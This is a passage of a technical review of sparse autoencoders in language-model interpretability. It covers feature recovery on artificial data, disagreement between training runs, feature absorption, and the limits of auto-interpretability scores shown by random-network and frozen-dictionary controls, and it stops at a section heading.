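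If all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero and the layer represents none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. More dimensions make superposition much easier. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so thousands of them can share the space with little interference.

In general, the hypothesis is that an activation vector x is

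x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ,

where the fⱼ are feature directions, far more numerous than the dimensions of x, and the strengths aⱼ are never negative and mostly zero.

### The loss and its variants

An SAE tries to find the fⱼ from the activations alone. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and zⱼ is the activity of latent j. Training minimises

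‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The dictionary directions have length 1, so an SAE can't lower its sparsity penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate. Olshausen and Field prevented the same thing by rescaling their patterns. The main difference is speed, because an SAE computes the coefficients in one pass through a linear encoder, while the 1996 method adjusted them gradually for each image.

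The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of even a perfectly learned feature. If one feature is active at strength a and the SAE has its direction exactly right, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Newer versions control the number of active latents (whose average is called L0) more directly. *TopK* keeps the k largest activities for each input, and *BatchTopK* keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each latent. *Matryoshka* SAEs require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, then a larger part, and so on, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

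### The first readable dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One latent was active only on apostrophes, and deleting it mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token. To measure how interpretable the latents were across many examples, they used an *auto-interpretability score*. A language model describes a latent based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

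In the early layers, SAE latents scored well above single neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA. Their advantage over ICA disappeared by layer 4, and in the final layer they scored little better than any of these alternatives. The scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57; the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and the one for legal terms scored 0.19.

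Researchers at Anthropic reported latents for DNA sequences and legal language in a small model in 2023. In 2024 they scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with as many as 34 million latents. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount the best-known examples, which include the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. The Anthropic researchers could also *steer* the model by fixing a latent's activity while the model wrote. When they set the "transit infrastructure" latent to five times its maximum, the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

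Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found a latent that responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they raised its activity, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Some latents track a concept and affect what the model writes. But examples of these latents can't show what share of the model's features the dictionary contains, because nobody has a full list of those features.

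### Recovery when the features are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made such a list themselves by drawing 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They generated artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 of these directions, then trained four kinds of SAE on them. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match how the data was generated.

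When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, 20 wrong ones can still combine to approximate most of an activation. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict sparsity limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

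In real models, some features are much more common than others. When the researchers imitated this imbalance, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The features they found were almost all among the most frequent.

This happens because the loss averages the error over all inputs, so a feature affects it in proportion to how often the feature occurs. Korznikov and colleagues spread the feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 inputs down to 1 in 316,000. The most common tenth of the features then produce about 63 per cent of all activity, and the rarer half produce less than 1 per cent. An SAE that uses several extra latents to represent the common features more accurately can therefore lower the error more than one that learns the rare half perfectly.

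TopK's lead may be limited to this artificial setting. On real models, it did no better than the others against the frozen-dictionary controls the same researchers designed.

These artificial features were independent, unlike most concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. The SAEs had 4,096 latents because the researchers assumed that real SAEs also have fewer latents than there are features.

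The test used F1 to score how well each latent detected its closest feature. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches. The best SAE reached 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate. Matryoshka SAEs, which did poorly in the other test, did best here, perhaps because this test contains hierarchies. Rankings of architectures on artificial data depend heavily on what the designers put into the data.

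Better reconstruction sometimes came with worse recovery of the true features. *Matching pursuit* SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones missed. They reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. As the researchers packed the features more tightly, reconstruction improved further while recovery got worse.

In both of these tests, every feature was a single direction by construction, and the SAEs still missed many of them. Defenders of SAEs often suggest that failures on language models occur because the models' concepts aren't single directions. That may be true, but it doesn't explain these misses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect them, and concludes that SAEs generally can't recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

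### What happens when the sparsity is wrong

Korznikov's group could set L0 to the true value. Researchers studying a language model have to guess it, and most have treated the choice as a matter of preference. In the earlier *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a sparse autoencoder learns wrong features when L0 is set incorrectly.

Suppose "rain" and "umbrella" are perpendicular features of strength 1, half of the inputs with rain also have an umbrella, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. A latent for rain alone leaves a squared error of 0 without the umbrella and 1 with it, or 0.5 on average. A latent that points along "rain" plus half of "umbrella" leaves 0.25 in both cases. The mixed latent halves the average error, so training pushes the SAE toward it.

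Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents learned mixtures of features and had an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. In a smaller test, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away from that solution.

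The SAE also mixes features that rarely appear together, but with a minus sign. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature. At an L0 of 18, which is too high, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many correct latents, while at an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent.

Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In this example, this would rank the true dictionary below a wrong one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the dictionary directions overlap least, since directions that mix some of the same features are similar. This method found the right L0 in their artificial data. On Gemma 2 2B, it agreed with the L0 at which a few latents best predicted known concepts. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

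Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that one training method recovers every feature if the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures that meet certain conditions. The method adjusts each latent's bias until the latent is active at roughly a target frequency. The practical version sets different targets for different groups of latents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, report from this work that the method recovered all of 128 known features when the targets covered the right range, and 3.9 per cent when they didn't. TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 per cent at k = 20 to 23.4 per cent at k = 50.

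### Different seeds, different dictionaries

On a real model, researchers can at least check whether two training runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched latents one to one across each pair of SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

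TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their latents across runs, and SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. SAEs with the older penalty on total activity shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, even though TopK had the best recovery in Korznikov's test.

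Unshared latents tend to have lower auto-interpretability scores, but many are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The closest latent available to pair with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words.

This disagreement doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. If Llama has millions of features, two dictionaries of 131,000 could each contain a different selection of real ones. Larger dictionaries should then agree more, because they cover more of the list, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. (The extra latents might all be rare features, which each run would select differently, so this isn't decisive either.)

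Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a close match in another run. The average was 75 per cent. This is much higher than on Llama, but their dictionaries were smaller and they compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

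Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

Yet the unstable latents together occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they weren't just noise. Each run divided that subspace along different axes, which is the plain autoencoder's rotation problem confined to one region of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced it with artificial features packed into a few dimensions, where the SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features.

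According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one obstacle to statistical identifiability, or agreement between runs, is that most SAEs don't allow negative activations. A feature that can be either positive or negative then needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, and the standard theory of dictionary learning doesn't cover such pairs.

The fast linear encoder may also make dictionaries less consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces it with a separate search for the best coefficients for each input, much as Olshausen and Field did, and obtains more consistent dictionaries on both language and vision models. These dictionaries are not necessarily closer to the true features. The matching pursuit result is a reason for caution, because those SAEs also had a more powerful encoder, which fitted the overlap between features.

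### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes can divide the same concept differently. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the concept "starts with L" had *split* into two latents, one for lower-case "l" and one for capital "L". Splitting does little harm if people notice it, because both parts are still easy to name.

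*Absorption* is harder to notice. In another SAE, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". It responded to most words that begin with S, but not to "short". Latent 1085 responded to "short", "SHORT" and other variants instead.

The model still encoded the first letter of "short", and latent 1085 carried that information. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine. But on "short", latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally does. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

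The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + w, where s means "starts with S", w means "short", and the two are perpendicular with length 1. Two separate latents, each with activity 1, incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along (s + w)/√2 with activity √2 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Words that start with S but have no latent of their own still use the general "starts with S" latent. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by learning "starts with S, except for *short*".

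In a test with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they were independent. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent took over the general feature's direction. Chanin and colleagues found this failure, called absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

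Missing the word "short" matters little, but a latent used to detect deception could fail in the same way. If one kind of deception has its own latent, the general deception latent may not respond to it. Nobody would notice this by reading the texts that activate the general latent.

### Labels that fail on new text

Even without absorption, a latent's label can fit the texts it was based on but not others. Ronge and colleagues found a latent with the automatic label "references to coffee" that also responded to "coffin", evidently because both words begin with "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also responded to exposure in photography, and one labelled "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor". They chose these examples to illustrate the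 problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the opposite error, in which a latent stays inactive on text that should activate it. They gave a language model examples that activated a latent and asked it for ten similar texts. Because the method uses the examples directly, a bad label can't cause a failure. They applied it to a dictionary with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B.

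Of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the newly generated texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. People judged 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent for genuine examples, so the misses were due to the latents rather than to flaws in the generated texts.

That is only 6 per cent of the readable latents, but the selection favoured well-behaved ones because Tian and colleagues had excluded rare latents and those that didn't reliably respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, even though they reconstruct better.

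### A useful description that isn't the model's own

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. On this view, it doesn't matter much that another training run would divide the space differently. Similarly, the supermarket could use its ten piles of receipts to rearrange the shelves even if the piles didn't match customers' reasons for shopping.

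This defence has some merit. An SAE can draw attention to a concept that nobody was looking for, whereas a supervised classifier can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and collected labels for. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies and found that an SAE's usefulness depends on the task and on what it is compared with. One benchmark tested whether steering could make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while steering with the same difference computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised classifier to predict a known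 concept, and trying direct activation steering to control a model's output. An SAE is more attractive when a large, reusable vocabulary helps with many questions or with open-ended exploration.

According to the survey, a dictionary can miss a feature because the feature isn't a single direction, the sparsity rule is unsuitable, the training data contain too few examples, or the encoder computes poor coefficients. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others, so the survey recommends measuring reconstruction, recovery and the effect on the model's behaviour separately. It also notes that a latent can be useful for controlling the model even when the explanation of what the latent does inside the model is wrong.

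The pragmatic defence doesn't cover everything people do with SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues point out that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so each latent has to be meaningful on its own, not just as part of a group. The defence also gives up the most ambitious hope for the method, which Paulo and Belrose trace to earlier work at Anthropic. The hope was to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. An incomplete dictionary can't support such a guarantee, because the model might represent the lie in a direction the dictionary lacks.

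## Readable features from random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can hold millions of latents, far more than people can inspect, so most claims about their readability rely on auto-interpretability scores. Two research groups tested how informative a high score is by applying the scores to systems where they expected training to have found little or nothing. One group trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The other trained SAEs on trained language models but fixed part of each SAE at or near random values. Many of the scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs.

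### How to score one latent

The correlation score that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from *simulation*, a method that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023. Simulation is expensive because a language model has to predict the latent's activity on every token of the test texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that later software cut the cost about 150-fold by using open models and having them make simpler judgements.

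One method that takes less compute is *detection*, and SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the steps for a single latent. The program runs the language model on a body of text, records the latent's activity and cuts out windows of 21 tokens. It puts brackets around every token where the latent's activity exceeds 1 per cent of its maximum, then gives 15 of these windows to a language model, which writes a short description of the latent. A judge, also a language model, gets the description and 14 new windows without brackets, and lists those in which it predicts the latent is active. The score is the fraction of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

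Suppose the description is "names of dog breeds" and the latent is active in four of the 14 windows. If the judge picks three of those four and one inactive window, it gets 12 of the 14 right and the latent scores 0.86. But a judge that always answered "none" would score 0.71, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how many windows are active. With equal numbers of active and inactive windows, guessing scores 0.5 on average.

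*Fuzzing*, another method that takes little compute, marks some tokens in each text and has a judge decide whether they fit the description. In an example from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), the description is about the "tight end" position in American football. The judge should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject a text about coaches with "about" and "men" marked.

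Researchers usually average the scores of 100 or 200 latents and report the result as a property of the SAE. All three methods test only whether a description predicts when a latent is active, so a high score doesn't show that the language model uses the latent or had to learn anything for the latent to exist.

### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. The third used the model's weights from before training.

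They also needed a control that should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector. The word "dog", for example, had a different vector each time it appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control was near chance. The detection results were similar. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

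The latents themselves were different. One latent in the twelfth layer of an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, Asics shoes or equipment for practising medical tasks. Another, in layer 20 of a randomised network, evidently responded to the letters "Stark" and not to a person or place, since it activated on Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company.

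To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

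The scores were similar because a latent for one word is easy to describe. In the random networks, latents that responded to more varied tokens tended to score worse. Only the trained networks also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. Averaging the scores over 100 latents hides this difference.

The scores of trained and random networks do not always overlap. Random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively poorly, and earlier work at Anthropic found that the scores clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. SAEs also extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its sparse structure corresponds to meaning. A rare word such as "serendipitous" already represents a concept, but a useful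 chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### Why random weights leave readable structure

A random network can pass on sparse structure that was already in its input. Suppose the input follows the superposition formula, written here as x = Dz, with the feature directions as the columns of D and their strengths in z. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

W changes the feature directions but not the feature strengths. Take the three directions from the example of superposition, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and let W turn (x, y) into (2x + y, y). The new directions are (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). If only one feature is active at a time, the points still lie along three lines, and an SAE can still search for them.

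Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with three sparse features through a small random network with ReLUs, and the scatter plot still had three arms. Fewer points lay between the arms than before, so the network may have sharpened the structure.

Their larger simulation, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five active at once, complicates this explanation. Before the data passed through a random network, SAEs could describe it much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that random networks make their output fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

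Readability, though, seems to come from the text. In the control with random token vectors, the network was fully trained but the tokens had no consistent vectors, and scores fell almost to chance. Sparsity that a network creates from noise has no consistent connection to words, so nobody could describe it with them. This is a clear case of inherited structure. The "trainers" latent accurately describes the activations, but the network did not have to learn anything to produce it.

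### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that SAEs can reconstruct activations while missing most of the true features. They also ran a control on real language models, training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in the normal way and then three restricted versions on the same data.

The *frozen decoder* fixes the dictionary directions at random values, so training adjusts only the encoder and the biases. The *frozen encoder* fixes the random projection that determines how strongly each latent responds to an input, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary directions. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each dictionary direction move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

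The comparison used four measures. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. The auto-interpretability score comes from a detection test on 200 latents, each with 50 texts that activate it and 50 that don't. Probing tests how well one latent, or the best five, can predict a concept such as a person's profession. Editing tests whether replacing some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

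The average auto-interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active on average.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
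| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, and support this by using the best baseline for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline for reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85 for the trained SAEs), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), and the frozen decoder is the best for probing (0.69 against 0.72). No single baseline comes this close on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder is clearly worse at probing with five latents, and the frozen decoder loses a third of the explained variance and most of the ability to edit.

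The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the model's activations. Its directions are random, but the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most.

"Match" is also too strong statistically. Across the two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing, even though there were only three training runs of each kind. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.016 for auto-interpretability. By this rough standard, the probing gap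 of 0.03 could be noise, but the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, though small.

The editing scores should be compared with 0.5 rather than 0, because they average the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else. An edit that did nothing would fail completely on the first, succeed completely on the second, and score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama, the fully trained SAE scored 0.53, while one frozen decoder that had broken down and explained none of the variance still scored 0.49. In these layers, the baselines match the trained SAE mainly because the trained SAE hardly succeeds at the task. Layer 12 of Gemma is a better test, and there the soft-frozen decoder performs about as well as the trained SAE.

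### How much a frozen dictionary can learn

The argument from these baselines depends on their being unable to learn much. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that if a true feature points in an arbitrary direction, the chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with the model's features, so its good scores aren't evidence that it found them.

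The calculation is right, but it asks whether a direction can match a feature exactly. Suppose s is the starting direction, t is a feature perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. The direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

also has length 1, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore get about 30 times closer to a feature than chance would, by turning 37 degrees from where it started.

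The rule doesn't restrict the encoder at all. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the auto-interpretability score depends only on that activity, so a soft-frozen latent could respond to exactly the right texts while its dictionary direction is still mostly random. The same applies when the decoder is fully frozen. Comparing the encoders of soft-frozen and ordinary SAEs that started from the same random values would show how much they had learned in common.

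Korznikov and colleagues also tested a tighter rule, with a minimum cosine of 0.95. A direction can then reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This supports their view that the scores depend little on the dictionary directions, but the scores may still depend on learning, because the encoder was free to learn.

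The frozen encoder is the stricter control for readability because a random projection determines what each latent responds to. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, a surprisingly large share for random projections, and a few had labels as abstract as those of trained SAEs. But a trained SAE scored much higher, with an average of 0.90, so the score does detect learning in this comparison.

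Korznikov and colleagues also give a simpler explanation for the probing results, which is that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The language model here is fully trained, so its activations already separate many concepts, and even a random direction captures some of that information.

### False features or uninformative scores

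Both groups conclude from these controls that the usual scores can't establish whether SAE latents are real features. They don't conclude that the latents aren't real, and the evidence favours their more limited conclusion. The entropy measurements showed that the trained and random networks contained different latents, but the average score did not reflect the difference. If real features and inherited ones would both score near 0.9, a score of 0.9 is not evidence for either. The stronger evidence against SAE latents comes from artificial data with known features and from the disagreement between training runs.

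Lamsiyah and colleagues note that random networks and random SAE components test different possible sources of apparent interpretability. Using a random network tests whether readable features require a trained language model, and using a frozen SAE tests whether they require a trained dictionary. So an SAE could beat its frozen versions by a wide margin and still have found only structure that came from the text.

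*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found faults in the scoring itself. The study varied the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. Fuzzing, the main measure in the experiment on random networks, was the least reliable. When only the wording of the descriptions for Pythia-160M changed, stable differences between latents accounted for only 24 per cent of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with 82 per cent for detection. But this unreliability alone can't explain the overlap between trained and random networks, because averages over many latents are much steadier than individual scores, and detection showed the same overlap.

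A fuzzing score can be high even if the description is never read. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs. Neuronpedia's software marks more tokens in the false examples (3.6 on average) than in the true ones (1.9). A rule that only counts the marks, given how many the false examples carry, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the descriptions. On 500 new latents, a similar rule without that information was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for the language models.

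But the language models don't seem to have used this clue. Removing it didn't change the score of the one judge that Chen tested for it. The noise control in the Pythia experiment also suggests that the judges relied on the descriptions, since a judge that counted marks could have scored well there too. The descriptions do carry information. On texts without such clues, one model's predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.33 on average when it had the right description, and at 0.01 when it had another latent's.

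The scores can also distinguish systems that differ enough. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in ordinary transformers scored between 0.57 and 0.67, where chance is 0.5. Neurons in a transformer designed to have few neurons active at once scored 43 per cent higher than those in an ordinary model with equal predictive performance. So the scores do measure how easy units are to describe, but they are a poor guide to whether a unit reflects anything the network learned.

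### The readability of a transformer's own units

If the purpose of an SAE is to provide readable units, it should at least beat the units that the language model already has. Each layer of a transformer contains a *feed-forward* network, which computes roughly

output = Σᵢ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the input and φ is a nonlinear function. Each unit has a *key* kᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a *value* vᵢ, the direction it adds to the output. An SAE has the same form, with the encoder supplying the keys and the dictionary supplying the values. But the feed-forward units need no extra training, and they are certainly part of the model.

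Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, scored these units with SAEBench. They also tried keeping only the ten most active units for each token and setting the rest to zero. The table gives the auto-interpretability scores for a middle layer of each model.

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.78 | 0.82 |
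| Key-value units, ten most active | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Key-value units, all | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Key-value units of a random network | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Keeping only the ten most active units almost eliminates the SAE's advantage in interpretability. But in Gemma those ten units explain only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE. All the units together reproduce the output exactly, but in Gemma their interpretability scores are only slightly better than those of a random network's units. The title's "nearly as interpretable" therefore holds best for a version that discards most of what the layer computes. An SAE combines readability and reconstruction better, though its lead in readability is smaller than comparisons with raw neurons had suggested.

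One of the researchers also judged 200 units from Gemma, 50 from each of four sources, without knowing which source each unit came from. Nine of the 50 SAE latents responded to a recognisable concept, as did nine of the units from the top-ten version and eight of the ordinary key-value units. The researcher found no clear pattern in 35 of the SAE latents, even though SAE latents from the same layer averaged 0.78 on the automated score. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but it is another reason not to treat that score as the proportion of latents people can understand.

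The fourth source was a *transcoder*, a sparse network that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. It produced 11 conceptual units, slightly more than the layer itself did. Yet 66 per cent of the transcoder's directions had a cosine below 0.3 with every value direction in the layer, and only 3 per cent closely matched one, with a cosine above 0.9. The transcoder may have separated the layer's mixed units into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. Ye and colleagues could not tell which, and the readability scores don't distinguish between these explanations because both sets of units score well.

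## The inductive biases that explain the successes

A random network can yield readable units because the text already contains the structure. In most of the other cases too, several solutions were "tied", meaning they scored equally or nearly so on the main objective, and something else determined which one resulted. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Main objective | Tied solutions | What broke the tie | Property of the data this relied on | Result without that property |
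|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Rebuild image patches | Rotated codes | Sparsity penalty, after whitening | Edges make some filters respond rarely but strongly | Theory predicts no localised filters for phase-scrambled images |
| β-VAE | Rebuild images from a noisy code | Rotated codes | Noise uncorrelated between coordinates | Factors change the image in perpendicular directions and by unequal amounts | Faint added patterns cut the score on Shapes3D from 0.60 to 0.09 |
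| Clustering and topic models | Fit k centres or k topics | Different cuts through a round cloud; blended topics | Choice of k; assumed shape of the groups | Separate groups; documents on few topics | k-means still reported clusters in every sample from one correlated group |
| Word embeddings | Predict which words occur together | Rotated vectors | Nothing, because offsets survive rotation | Attributes affect co-occurrence separately | No direct test; removing the related pairs lowered accuracy from 52 to 44 per cent |
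| Self-supervised image models | Match two altered views of a photograph | Rotated vectors; vectors swapped between photographs | Choice of alterations; architecture | Alterations change only what the user wants to ignore | Accuracy on object class was 0.28 with crops alone, against 0.97 with crops and colour shifts |
| Grid cells | Predict simulated place cells | Mixtures of waves with similar wavelengths | Non-negative activity | Place cells with a suppressed surround | Networks with more realistic place cells tracked position without grid cells |
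| Sparse autoencoders | Rebuild activations | Many dictionaries | Sparsity rule; random starting weights | Few features active at once, all about equally common | With unequal frequencies, the best SAE's recovery fell from 99.9 to 43 per cent |
| Random networks | Rebuild activations | Many dictionaries | Sparsity rule | Each word enters the network as a consistent vector | Readability scores fell almost to chance |

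### Symmetries and what breaks them

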